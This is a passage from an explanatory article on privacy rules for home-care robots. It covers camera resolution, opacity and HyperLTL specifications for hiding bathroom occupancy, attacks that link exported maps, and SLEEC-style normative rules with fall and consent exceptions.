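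Depth measurements can restore some of the lost information. Huang, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB*, combined a 640 × 480 depth image with a 16 × 12 colour image. Text-recognition software correctly read 331 of 384 pieces of text in ordinary pictures, but none in the depth images or the coarse colour ones. A robot using this combination located five of six pieces of furniture and doors in a real room. The privacy tests covered text, hair colour, eye colour and glasses, but not bodies, and a sharp depth image can still show the shape and posture of someone on the toilet. Earlier researchers had also recognised people's activities in colour images of only 16 × 12 pixels.

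In both robot experiments, the cameras captured sharp images, which software then reduced to low resolution. The researchers leave tests with real low-resolution sensors to future work. Without such a sensor, a robot's "low-detail" camera has the same weakness as blurring, because the sharp original is briefly in memory, where an intruder who controls the robot can copy it.

Other researchers want to remove the detail before it becomes digital. *To image, or not to image* (2022) describes optics that erase unwanted kinds of object from the light before it reaches the sensor. *The Need for Inherently Privacy-Preserving Vision in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls for robot vision that captures no images and allows none to be reconstructed. The French telecoms company Orange describes a camera for devices such as robot vacuums that filters the picture in its lens and electronics.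 The researchers have tried the idea in simulation.

Cameras that process images after capture are already going into bathrooms. *A Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Behavior Recognition System via Edge-Cloud Collaboration* (2026) reports on a device in the ceiling of a public restroom that looks like an ordinary dome camera. It converts each picture into abstract features on the spot, and staff receive only text and icons, such as an alert that someone is smoking. *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains that text alone left no evidence when people disputed an alert, and proposes also showing moving outlines of the scene, which would reveal more than the text and icons do.

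The rule G(*bath* → ¬*cam*) forbids capturing an image at all, so a robot breaks it even if its software blurs the image right afterward or its sensor has only 256 pixels. A resident may decide that coarse images are acceptable, but that is a different rule, and they should choose it knowingly. The protection this second rule gives also depends on the hardware. If a robot lowers its resolution only near people, its sensor can still capture at the higher resolution, and an intruder could switch it back. A sensor with only 16 × 16 pixels removes that possibility, and a shutter over the lens prevents even the coarse image.

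## Rules about information, or what shared data and behaviour reveal

A robot that shares no images can still reveal when the resident is in the bathroom. Suppose the resident's daughter has an app that shows which room the robot is in and whether its camera is on. The camera helps the robot steer, so the robot switches it off in the bathroom only when a motion sensor detects someone there. The table shows what the app displays when the robot brings a towel.

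| | Camera off only when occupied | Camera always off in the bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is in the bathroom | bathroom, camera off | bathroom, camera off |
| Nobody is in the bathroom | bathroom, camera on | bathroom, camera off |

With the conditional rule, the daughter can infer from "camera off" that someone is in the bathroom. Blurring the images would not help, because she doesn't need to see any. With the unconditional rule, G(*bath* → ¬*cam*), the app displays the same thing whether or not the bathroom is occupied. A check that only traces where the software copies its data could miss this difference between the rules, since the app never receives the value of *occupied*.

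### Why LTL cannot express the requirement

The resident wants an information rule under which nobody can tell from the app whether the bathroom is occupied. Suppose an engineer claims that an LTL formula φ expresses this rule. We can test φ on three robots that each visit the bathroom once.

- The "always off" robot reveals nothing, so φ must be true of all its runs. In one of them, someone is in the bathroom and the camera is off.
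- The "always on" robot violates the camera rule but also reveals nothing about occupancy, so φ must be true of its runs too. In one of them, the bathroom is empty and the camera is on.
- The "off only when occupied" robot has exactly these two runs. Since φ is true of both, it approves a robot that leaks.

No such formula exists, because an LTL formula is checked against one run at a time and the leak comes from the difference between two runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) explains that many security policies are "hyperproperties", meaning properties of a whole set of runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds that requirements about knowledge and robustness also depend on how several runs relate.

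### Opacity

The property that the resident wants is a form of opacity. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, defines it informally: whatever observers see, they must never be certain that the system is in a secret state now, was in one earlier or will enter one later. Formally, every run with the secret needs a lookalike without it:

∀s ∈ L_sec ∃t ∈ L_nonsec: P(s) = P(t).

L_sec contains the runs in which the secret occurs, and L_nonsec contains the rest. P maps each run to what the observer sees. For the daughter, P keeps only the room and the camera setting. The "always off" robot is opaque to her, but the "off only when occupied" robot isn't, because no run with an empty bathroom looks to her like the run with someone inside.

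Secrets about the present, the past and the future call for different requirements. Suppose the robot delivers the towel in the same way whether or not someone is showering, but returns 30 steps later to mop the floor if someone was. The daughter can't tell during the delivery whether anyone is there, so the robot satisfies current-state opacity. When it returns, she learns that someone was there earlier. K-step opacity requires the secret to stay hidden for K further steps, so this robot satisfies it for K = 20 and violates it for K = 40. Infinite-step opacity requires the secret to stay hidden permanently. Pre-opacity prevents the observer from predicting a secret event a certain number of steps ahead.

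*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, writes the usual form of opacity as G ¬K P *secret*, or "the observer never knows that the secret has occurred". The observer may still learn that the secret has not occurred, so this form does not protect against a burglar who wants to know that the flat is empty. A two-sided version prevents the observer from learning either that the secret has occurred or that it has not.

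Even the two-sided version only rules out certainty. Suppose the robot visits the bathroom 100 times and finds someone there 20 times. It switches its camera off on all 20 of those visits and, as a decoy, on 4 of the 80 visits when the bathroom is empty. The robot has one-sided opacity because "camera off" no longer proves that someone is there. But the bathroom is occupied on 20 of the 24 visits with the camera off, so the daughter can be 83% sure that someone is there. An engineer could instead require the probability of the secret to stay below a limit whatever the observer sees. Yin notes that this version is often undecidable, meaning no algorithm can check it for every system.

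### Opacity in HyperLTL

HyperLTL, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced, extends LTL with quantifiers over runs. ∀π means "for every run π" and ∃π′ means "there is a run π′". Each basic statement names the run it refers to, so *occupied*(π) means that the bathroom is occupied in run π. Let *seen* stand for everything the app displays at a step. Opacity for the bathroom is then

∀π ∃π′. G(*seen*(π) = *seen*(π′)) ∧ G ¬*occupied*(π′).

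For every run there must be another that looks the same throughout and in which nobody uses the bathroom.

Checking this takes a lot of computation, because a checker has to find a lookalike for every run. Yin reports that the problem is PSPACE-hard in general, and the usual method tracks sets of possible states, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the model. A 30-state model of a flat is small enough to check this way, but a detailed model of a robot may be too large.

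Clarkson and colleagues also give a stricter rule that is easier to check, called observational determinism. For the flat, it looks like this:

∀π ∀π′. *errand*(π) = *errand*(π′) → G(*seen*(π) = *seen*(π′)).

Two runs that start with the same errand must look the same throughout, regardless of who is in the bathroom. A checker can run two copies of the model side by side and search for a step at which they look different. For formulas like this one, with only one kind of quantifier, the time needed grows polynomially with the number of states. The rule also rejects some harmless robots, such as one that chooses between two routes at random.

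Timing can also reveal the secret. A robot that knocks and waits in the hall until the bathroom is free may take 20 minutes over a delivery that normally takes two. Anyone who can see the robot's position and the time can infer that the bathroom was occupied. Clarkson and colleagues describe the same problem in a program whose output never changes but whose running time depends on a secret number. If the app sends a message only when something changes, and without a timestamp, the runs should match message by message instead of step by step. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Li and Yin, 2022) shows how to rebuild a model so that each step corresponds to one observation, which allows a HyperLTL model checker to be used.

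### Planning a route that has a lookalike

A planner can use these formulas to choose what the robot does. Wang, Nalluri and Pajic (2019), in *Hyperproperties for Robotics*, had a robot cross a grid with obstacles while an observer saw only which row it was in. Their planner looks for two paths that both reach the goal and produce the same sequence of rows. In one version the paths share a start but take different routes, and in the other they start in different places. In one solution, the robot waits in the bottom row for two steps so that the other path can catch up.

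The planner turns the map and the formula into one logical problem and passes it to Z3, a general-purpose solver. Hiding the route took 0.12 seconds on a 10 × 10 grid, 2.9 seconds on 20 × 20, 24 seconds on 40 × 40 and 191 seconds on 60 × 60. A 40 m² flat divided into 640 squares falls between the 20 × 20 and 40 × 40 grids in size.

In the flat, a visitor in the living room may see the robot leave the hall but not which door it goes through. A trip to the bathroom then stays hidden if a trip to the bedroom could have taken just as long. Wang and colleagues' formula for hidden routes does not guarantee this, because it only requires the real path to differ somewhere from another path that looks the same to the visitor, and both could go through the bathroom. An engineer would have to add a requirement that the second path avoids the bathroom.

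*Secure-by-Construction Optimal Path Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner that hides where a delivery robot started from an observer who sees only whether the robot is on sand or grass. The most efficient route from the secret start crosses two patches of grass in a row, and no route from the other possible start does. The planner therefore chooses a less efficient route whose sequence of sand and grass could have come from either start. It works on pairs of states that look the same to the observer, so a map with 10 states needs at most 100 pairs before the planner combines them with the automaton for the task.

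*Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties for Signal Temporal Logics* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from movement between squares to the continuous motion of real robots. It uses HyperSTL, which adds quantifiers over runs to signal temporal logic. The simulated robot has a limited turning speed and can't drive sideways. It collects two kinds of packages and takes them to one of three destinations, one of which is secret. The planner found a path to the secret destination on which the robot could still have gone to another one four steps before arriving. In a second test with four destinations, at least three remained possible. Each step lasts half a second, so the guarantee protects the robot's intention until two seconds before it arrives.

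The three observers differ a great deal:

| Planner | What the observer sees and knows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | the robot's row | its route or its starting point |
| Yang and colleagues | sand or grass, and a map of the possible moves | its starting point |
| Zhao and colleagues | its exact position at every step, how it can move and what its task is, but not the controls it has chosen | its destination, until shortly before it arrives |

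All three planners need a lookalike only for the path that the robot takes. *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (2026) defends this weaker requirement because requiring a lookalike for every secret path can make a solvable planning problem appear unsolvable. In its example, a robot that waits one step before entering the secret state looks just like one that never goes there. But the lookalike has to be believable. If the robot in the flat never makes long trips to the bedroom, a long absence from the hall still reveals a trip to the bathroom.

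### Saying what the observer should learn

The daughter may need to know that the towel arrived, or that her father has been out of bed today. *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018) lets an engineer specify conditions, called stipulations, on what an observer must and must not learn.

At each moment, the observer has a list of the states the world could be in, given what the observer has seen, what the observer knows about the robot's plan, and the layout of the world. A stipulation is a logical formula about this list. It can keep a fact secret by requiring the list to contain both states in which the fact is true and states in which it is false. It can ensure that the observer learns a fact by requiring the fact to be true in every state on the final list, or false in every one. The engineer also specifies a "disclosure policy",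 which determines what the observer sees of each action and sensor reading. For example, it can make "turn left" and "turn right" look the same.

In one test, a robot inspects a nuclear site. The inspectors must learn whether radioactivity is high without learning which of two types of facility it is. The type determines where the robot has to measure, so the robot must find it out and still keep it from the inspectors. On a 3 × 4 grid, the software found a plan for a given disclosure policy in 11 seconds. When it had to find the policy as well, it returned nothing within a reasonable time. It found both only in a tiny five-sided world, where the robot drove at least one unnecessary lap so that the observer could not tell two charging stations apart.

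### How knowing the plan leaks

The same researchers apply stipulations to a home in *What does my knowing your plans tell me?* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018). An autonomous wheelchair takes a patient wherever he asks to go. It uses motion sensors to detect which bedrooms are occupied, and it must not enter those. A therapist should be able to check that the patient gets some fresh air every day, in the front or back yard. But when a guest is staying, the patient doesn't want anyone to learn which bedroom the guest is in.

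The wheelchair's plan includes checking whether the master bedroom is occupied, and its next moves depend on the result. An unusual route could have many explanations, but an observer who knows the plan can rule out those it doesn't allow. The only one left may be that the guest is in the master bedroom.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish four levels of observer knowledge. The observer may know the exact plan, know that the plan is one of several, know only that the robot is pursuing its goal, or know only the layout of the home. In a test with a 12-state model of the home and an 8-state plan, the stipulations failed when the observer knew the exact plan and held when the observer knew only the layout.

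Yin describes the same distinction for opacity. If the observer doesn't know how the robot decides, any physically possible run can serve as the lookalike, but if the observer does know, it must be a run that the robot's program could produce. For a home robot, it is safer to assume that the observer knows, because thousands of households may own the same model and anyone who buys one can study how it behaves.

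Like the camera, the wheelchair leaks information because its privacy rule depends on a secret condition, and its visible behaviour shows whether that condition was true. A rule against driving through any bedroom on the way to the yard would remove this leak, if there is another route. If the condition has to stay, the robot can make the two cases look alike, for example by always taking the longer route.

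### Maps that leave the home

Robots also send out maps, which contain far more than the few simple facts about the robot that the observer has seen so far. Zhang, Shell and O'Kane recall the public outcry in 2017 over iRobot's interest in selling maps of its customers' homes. A manufacturer may also want a map so that its servers can plan routes, even if all the images stay on the robot.

Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, measured what such maps reveal. They used 120 simulated household scenes from AI2-THOR, a simulator for household robots. They trained their attacks on 80 scenes, chose the best ones on another 20 and tested them on the last 20. The robot exported the space it could drive through in one of three formats, none of which named any objects:

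- The metric map gives true positions and distances.
- The normalised map keeps the shape of the free space but removes its absolute position and scale.
- The topological map contains only places and the connections between them.

The robot reached its goal in all 1,000 trials with each format, and its paths were equally long, but the privacy results differed greatly between formats. The main attack tested "linkability", which is whether an attacker given a distorted copy of a map could pick the matching scene out of 20. In other attacks, the attacker guessed the type of room and whether the scene contained a privacy-sensitive object. The scores for these guesses are F1 scores averaged over the categories, where 1 means every guess was right.

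| | Metric | Normalised | Topological | Uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation success | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | |
| Linkability | 0.970 | 0.532 | 0.782 | 0.050 |
| Type of room | 0.736 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.100 |
| Sensitive object present | 0.928 | 0.412 | 0.567 | 0.444 |
| Linkability in the second set of houses | 1.000 | 0.573 | 0.497 | 0.050 |

Uploading only anonymous maps does little to protect the resident if the maps are metric, because anyone who already had a map of the flat with the resident's name on it could probably find the anonymous copy. The normalised map is much safer and doesn't make the robot navigate any worse, but an attacker still finds the right scene about half the time.

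In the first set of scenes, the topological map revealed more than the normalised map, even though it contains no distances. Xu and Ayday then repeated the navigation test on 120 computer-generated houses from ProcTHOR, many of them with several rooms. There the normalised map revealed more, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear which of the two formats reveals more in these houses. The metric map was the most linkable in both sets.

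Xu and Ayday also tested what the robot reveals when it goes to fetch something. If it sends the server a label such as "medicine", the label reveals what the robot is looking for. The robot can instead find the object on its own map and send only the region to drive to. This cut the attacker's score for inferring the type of object from 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded in 99.5% of trials. But the server also receives the layout, from which an attacker could infer the type of room (0.644) and the presence of a sensitive object (0.913) equally well with or without the label.

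To avoid collisions, the robot exported each obstacle as an unnamed box. An attacker could use the sizes and positions of the boxes to recover the type of object with a score of 0.704, compared with 0.002 for an uninformed guess. Rounding the measurements to one decimal place lowered this to 0.556 but also made the collision checks less accurate, reducing their score from 1.000 to 0.950. The attacker could still identify the type of room every time.

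Xu and Ayday took these measurements against particular attackers, without using a physical robot, and state that they offer no formal guarantee. They created the distorted maps by altering the originals, so linking two maps that a robot made on different days may be harder. Linking maps could be easier for an attacker who collects many exports from the same home, but they did not test this.

### Proofs and attack tests

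A proof of opacity covers every run of the model and every possible method of inference. If the app shows the daughter the same thing in both cases, no amount of computing power will help her tell them apart. But the proof assumes that P describes everything the observer sees. *SoK* lists several leaks that a model of rooms and camera settings would leave out. One attack recovers spoken digits by using a robot vacuum's laser scanner to measure how nearby objects vibrate. Another uses a nearby phone to work out what a robot is doing from the sound of its motors. A third exploits ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, in which even the metadata of poorly protected messages can reveal what a robot is doing.

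Observers may also learn something together that neither could alone, for example if the daughter sees the app and a neighbour sees the bathroom light. Yin describes versions of opacity for cooperating observers, but most results assume a single observer who only watches. Those results don't cover an intruder who takes control of the robot and can drive it to the bathroom door.

Attack tests need no model of the observer's reasoning, and they can use whatever data the robot sends. However, a low score may only mean that the attack was poor. Xu and Ayday's first attack on the metric map used only a summary of it and scored 0.405 at detecting sensitive objects, slightly worse than an uninformed guess. That result alone would have suggested that the map was safe, but an attack that used the full layout of the same map scored 0.928.

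The choice between the two methods depends on the data. Occupancy is a single yes-or-no secret, and the app shows only a few values, so an engineer can write down P and prove the rule. Nobody has a comparable model of everything a floor plan reveals about the people who live there, so attack tests are the best available evidence for maps, although not sending the map is safer.

An engineer can check a rule about occupancy with both a proof and an experiment. After proving that the app shows the same thing whether or not someone is in the bathroom, they could record 200 of the robot's towel deliveries, half of them with the bathroom occupied, and train a classifier to guess which ones those were. The classifier should get everything an outsider could pick up, including network traffic, timing and motor noise. If it does clearly better than chance on new deliveries, the model used in the proof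 has left out a channel that reveals occupancy.

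## Exceptions for falls, consent and conflicting duties

Suppose the robot is bringing the towel when the resident slips in the shower and falls to the bathroom floor. The constraint G(*bath* → ¬*cam*) forbids the robot to use its camera there under any circumstances.

### Whether the ban needs an exception

The ban exists to protect the resident, and most people would probably accept being filmed for a few minutes if it let a paramedic see that they were bleeding or unconscious. An exception is also practical, because a family that fears a fall may reject a bathroom rule without one, leaving the resident with no protection on the days when nobody falls.

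On the other hand, an exception lets the robot switch the camera on, and sooner or later it will do so by mistake. Suppose a fall detector raises one false alarm a week, and the robot starts filming if the resident doesn't respond. If the resident fails to respond to one in ten false alarms, the robot makes about five needless recordings a year. If the resident really falls once a year, about five in six recordings are mistakes. Anyone who can fake the fall signal can also look into the bathroom. An absolute ban avoids both problems and is easier to check.

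A robot can get help without taking a picture, which narrows the disagreement over camera exceptions. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe a robot that helps people dress and can call a support team by voice alone, since the user may be undressed. A robot under an absolute camera ban could do the same. The case for an exception therefore depends only on what the camera adds to a voice call, which is most when the resident can't speak.

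### From principles to rules with exceptions

Townsend and colleagues call their rules SLEEC rules because they come from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. They begin with general principles, such as preventing harm, respecting autonomy and protecting privacy. A robot can't act on "autonomy", so they choose something concrete to stand for it, such as the user's consent, and connect that to something the robot can do, such as recognising speech. The result is a preliminary rule. Users, carers, lawyers and others then look for principles the rule would undermine, decide which principle matters most in that situation, and add an exception, or "defeater". An exception can cause new harm, so they repeat the process until nobody has a serious new concern.

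Their main example starts from autonomy. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. This could expose the user to the neighbours, so the rule includes the exception "unless the user is undressed", in which case the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Because a refusal might badly upset the user, a second exception has the robot open the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed.

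The last step is debatable, since someone in great distress may not notice who can see in. Townsend and colleagues mention that the curtains could also open at night if the lights are off. Switching off the light or fetching a dressing gown would often serve both principles, but such options are easy to miss in a process for deciding which principle matters most.

### What the words mean exactly

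Other researchers have turned this pattern into a formal language. Its rules have the form "when *trigger* then *response* within *time* unless *condition* then *other response*". Triggers and responses are events, written with a capital letter. Conditions use measures, which are values that the robot can read at any moment, such as whether the user is undressed. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define the rules over traces in which every state has a time:

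- "*E* within 4 minutes" requires *E* to happen at least once in the four minutes after the trigger.
- "not *E* within 4 minutes" forbids *E* during those four minutes and puts no limit on it afterwards.
- "otherwise" introduces a fallback, which becomes due if the robot misses the first deadline.
- The robot reads the conditions when the trigger occurs. If they change later, the rule does not.

"Within" sets the latest time for an action but not the earliest, which is easy to get wrong. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, write rules for a robot whose user refuses medicine. The plain-language version of one rule says that the robot should wait two hours before giving a critical medicine that isn't urgent. The formal version requires the robot to give the medicine "within 2 h", which also allows it to give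 the medicine immediately to a person who has just refused it. The formal version also applies only to low urgency, although the plain-language version covers both medium and low urgency.

### The dispute over "unless"

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that the sentence "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" only suggests that the curtains stay closed if the user is undressed, though many readers conclude that they do. It is only a suggestion because a speaker can take it back without contradiction. For example, someone can say that Ana will come to the meeting unless she is in Rome, and then add that she might join by video from there. "Unless" therefore just means "if not", and the rule has to add "in which case" to specify what the robot does when the user is undressed.

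A rule that tells a robot to open the curtains "unless undressed" doesn't protect privacy if it ends there, because the exception removes the robot's duty to open them but still allows it to do so.

With *a* for "the user asks", *d* for "dressed", *h* for "highly distressed", *o* and *n* for the duties to open the curtains and to leave them closed, and *s* for the duty to explain, Troquard and colleagues translate the full curtain rule as

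(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*).

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, object to treating "unless" as a logical connective. If "*p* unless *q*" means "*p* or *q*", then a rule with two exceptions could mean *p* ∨ *q* ∨ *r*, where either exception lifts the duty, or (*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ (*p* ∨ *r*), where the duty is lifted only if both exceptions hold. They prefer "if … then … else". For example, if the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains; else, if the user is not highly distressed, it leaves them closed; else it opens them.

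For the curtains, both versions give the same answer in every case. They can differ from a third reading when a rule has several exceptions, as in this one:

when *LeaveRequest* then *Leave* unless *showering* then *WaitOutside* unless *fallen* then *StayAndCall*.

Suppose the resident has fallen in the living room and tells the robot to leave. Troquard and colleagues treat the second exception as an exception to the first, so it applies only if the resident is showering. Here the resident is not showering, so the robot leaves. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give priority to the outermost exception, so the robot stays and calls for help. Troquard and colleagues mention this alternative bracketing in a footnote.

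The real advantage of "if … then … else" is that it forces the writer to choose an order for the conditions, but the order has to be right. Assadi and Inverardi's general template puts the original condition first. A curtain rule that followed the template exactly would begin "if the user asks, open the curtains", and the robot would open them without checking the exceptions. Their own curtain rule avoids this by checking first whether the user is dressed.

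One approach replaces yes-or-no conditions with scores. In its example, a T-shirt counts 0.4, trousers 0.5 and a nightgown 0.8, and a user whose clothes add up to at least 0.8 counts as dressed. Age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature give a distress score, and if it is above 0.6, the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. The thresholds turn the scores back into yes or no, so somebody still has to justify 0.6. The vital signs could also reflect a fever rather than distress. The robot also has to see the clothes to score them, which a bathroom ban rules out.

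### A smoke alarm and a refusal of help

Calinescu and colleagues work through rules for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of them, with shortened names, are:

- R2: when *SmokeAlarm* then *Call* within 2 minutes.
- R3: when *PersonOnFloor* then *Call* within 4 minutes, unless not *assents*, then not *Call* within 4 minutes.

*Call* means calling emergency support. R3 lets a person who has fallen refuse an ambulance, but it can conflict with R2. If the person refuses help and a smoke alarm sounds half a minute later, R2 requires a call in the next two minutes and R3 forbids one.

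The SLEEC-TK toolkit can find this conflict. It translates the rules into a process notation that marks each unit of time with a special event. A model checker then searches for runs in which the robot can't follow both rules in a pair.

Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. They give the original ban as four minutes in their list of rules but three in their explanation. The table shows what difference this makes if the fall and the refusal both happen at minute 0 and no call has been made before then.

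| Smoke alarm | Call due by | Four-minute ban | Three-minute ban | One-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes before the fall | minute 0.5 | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| minute 0.5 | minute 2.5 | conflict | conflict | no conflict |
| minute 1.5 | minute 3.5 | conflict | no conflict | no conflict |
| minute 2.5 | minute 4.5 | no conflict | no conflict | no conflict |

After an alarm at minute 2.5, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time, so neither figure supports their claim that R3 blocks the call if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. The repair works for every alarm that follows the fall, but it fails in the first row, where the robot has used most of its two minutes when the person falls and refuses help.

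A better fix would be to split *Call* into two events, one for falls and one for fires, because refusing an ambulance doesn't mean refusing the fire brigade.

A worse fault in R3 is that *assents* is false both when the person says no and when they are unconscious. The robot must then leave an unconscious person without help for four minutes, and no rule requires it to call afterwards. The two rules don't contradict each other here, so a search for conflicts would miss the problem. To find it, somebody must first specify, as a purpose of the robot, that it should be able to call help for an unresponsive person. Feng and colleagues' tool LEGOS-SLEEC can then check whether the rules allow that.

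LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set of rules into first-order logic and has a solver look for a trace that fits a description. It makes five checks:

| Check | What the solver looks for | A problem if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | a trace that triggers the rule and keeps every rule | there is none |
| Situational conflict | a history with no violation so far, after which the robot must break some rule | there is one |
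| Redundancy | a trace that breaks this rule and keeps all the others | there is none |
| Over-restrictiveness | a trace that keeps every rule and includes something the robot should be able to do | there is none |
| Insufficiency | a trace that keeps every rule and includes a stated harm | there is one |

R3 fails the over-restrictiveness check. In the repaired version, the ban applies only if the person does not assent *and* is responsive, so the robot now calls on behalf of someone who doesn't react. The robot needs a new ability to tell whether a person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

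The rules still don't cover a person who says "I'm fine" and loses consciousness two minutes later. The robot checks the conditions at the time of the fall, so no rule requires it to call. When Calinescu and colleagues later describe the software that enforces the rule, they leave out the condition about responsiveness, and a programmer who followed that description would bring back the fault that the condition repaired. The description also gives the smoke alarm priority, which would settle the conflict in the first row of the timing table, but the rules themselves do not.

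### Consent that can end

A person can change a refusal or an agreement at any time. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) show how this affects a set of rules in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. Their system monitors a patient's vital signs with body sensors, and the patient can consent to full or partial monitoring. They represent each task by a variable that becomes true at a start event and false at an end event, and the same kind of variable can represent consent.

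Their formula for consent is

∀s: (*ConsentStatus* = *Full* ∧ s ∉ *Authorised*) → ¬*Monitor*(s).

The formula should restrict monitoring to the sensors the patient has authorised. As written, it does so only while the patient consents to full monitoring. Once they reduce their consent, this first condition is false and the formula allows everything. Deleting the condition would fix the formula.

LEGOS-SLEEC found two rules that conflicted if the patient switched to partial consent during outdoor monitoring. One required the system to stop monitoring, and the other required it to continue. To resolve the conflict, two requirements engineers met with the system's engineer, who explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the rule that stopped outdoor monitoring.

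When a patient withdrew consent to a measurement, the participants in a meeting, none of them patients, chose to anonymise the measurement instead of stopping it. This was only a case study, but the same could happen with a household robot if its camera can't be switched off separately. A robot can follow a rule on withdrawing consent only if its hardware makes withdrawal possible.

### A bathroom rule with a fall exception

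Here is a first attempt at the exception in the same language:

when *EnterBathroom* then not *CameraOn* within 60 minutes unless *fallen* then *CameraOn* within 1 minute.

The rule fails in several ways. If the resident falls five minutes after the robot enters, *fallen* was false when the rule was triggered, so the ban stays in force for another 55 minutes. The rule only forbids switching the camera on, so a camera that is already running when the robot enters may keep running. The rule also doesn't require the robot to ask for the resident's consent, or to switch the camera off again after a fall. If the robot needs its camera to set *fallen*, it has to break the ban to find out whether the exception applies.

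The last problem has a simple solution in principle. The user of the dressing robot wears a smartwatch that detects falls, according to the Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)*. A second attempt can use the watch's alarm as its trigger and treat permission to film as something with a start and an end:

- B1: when *FallAlarm* then *AskResident* within 10 seconds otherwise *CallSupport* within 1 minute.
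- B2: when *AnswerDue* then *CallSupport* within 1 minute unless *refusesHelp* then *AskResident* within 5 minutes.
- B3: when *AnswerDue* and *cameraAgreed* then *StartPermit*.
- B4: when *StartPermit* then *EndPermit* within 10 minutes.
- B5: when *ConsentWithdrawn* then *EndPermit* within 1 second.
- B6: when *HelperArrives* then *EndPermit* within 1 second.

A timer issues *AnswerDue* 30 seconds after each question, until the resident cancels the alarm on the watch. *CallSupport* is a voice call. *cameraAgreed* is true if the resident has just said yes. It is also true if they do not answer but agreed to this in advance, and a laser scanner near the floor detects someone lying there. The one-second limits leave time for a camera that takes 0.6 seconds to shut down.

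The ban itself is easier to keep in LTL, since "not … within" always needs a time limit. If *permit* is true from *StartPermit* until *EndPermit*, the ban becomes

G((*bath* ∧ ¬*permit*) → ¬*cam*).

The insufficiency check would still find a hole. B3 requires a permit if the resident agrees but doesn't forbid one if they refuse, just as "unless undressed" doesn't forbid opening the curtains. One more formula closes it:

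G(*StartPermit* → (*AnswerDue* ∧ *cameraAgreed*)).

The table shows how the finished rules handle seven cases.

| Case | Call for help | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| The resident asks the robot to look | yes | on for up to 10 minutes |
| The resident wants help but no camera | yes | off |
| The resident says they are fine | no, but the robot asks again | off |
| No answer from someone on the floor who agreed in advance | yes | on for up to 10 minutes |
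| No answer from someone on the floor who never agreed | yes | off |
| The watch drops off a shelf while its owner is in the shower and can't hear the question | yes, needlessly | off |
| The resident falls while the watch is on its charger | no | off |

In the sixth case, a robot without the laser scanner would film the person in the shower if they had agreed in advance. The last case is the most worrying, because many people take their watch off to wash. No well-formedness check will detect this problem, since the rules don't apply until the alarm sounds. The household needs a second trigger, such as a floor sensor or a microphone that reacts to a call for help.

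Others might decide the fifth case differently. Silence doesn't count as agreement, so the camera stays off, but the robot still calls. The advance agreement has to come from someone entitled to give it, and it should expire. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent needs to be renewed over days or weeks, whereas a robot decides in fractions of a second. If the agreement has lapsed, the robot can fall back on the voice call.

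### What experts found difficult

A household would need help to write rules like these, as professionals do. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with eight experts, including a lawyer, a doctor, an ethicist and two engineers. The experts wrote 233 rules from descriptions of what various systems could do, then checked them with the researchers' help and found 40 problems. Feng and colleagues report the same number of rules but 62 problems, and neither paper explains the difference.

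The experts had three main complaints:

- The tool did not point out typing errors, undefined events or wrong data types, so they had to guess why a rule failed.
- Its report on a conflict listed the value of every measure at every moment, although only a few mattered. The case studies had 25 measures on average.
- Its report on an insufficiency showed how the harm could occur but not which rules to change.

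Kolyakov and colleagues added error checking and shorter reports, then tested the new version with four people, all of whom worked faster with it than with the old one. By their figures, the average time fell by about 43% for conflicts and 52% for insufficiencies. The list of rules to change helped when it was short, but a list of nine was little better than reading all the rules. Four people are too few to measure the gain precisely.

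The checks also depend on what the experts thought to write down. R3 failed because somebody had stated that an unresponsive person should get help, and it would have passed if nobody had.

### Whether the list of exceptions is ever complete

Alan Turing argued in 1950 that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. The bathroom rules, for example, do not cover a guest who falls, a resident who speaks only Polish, or a child who plays with the watch.

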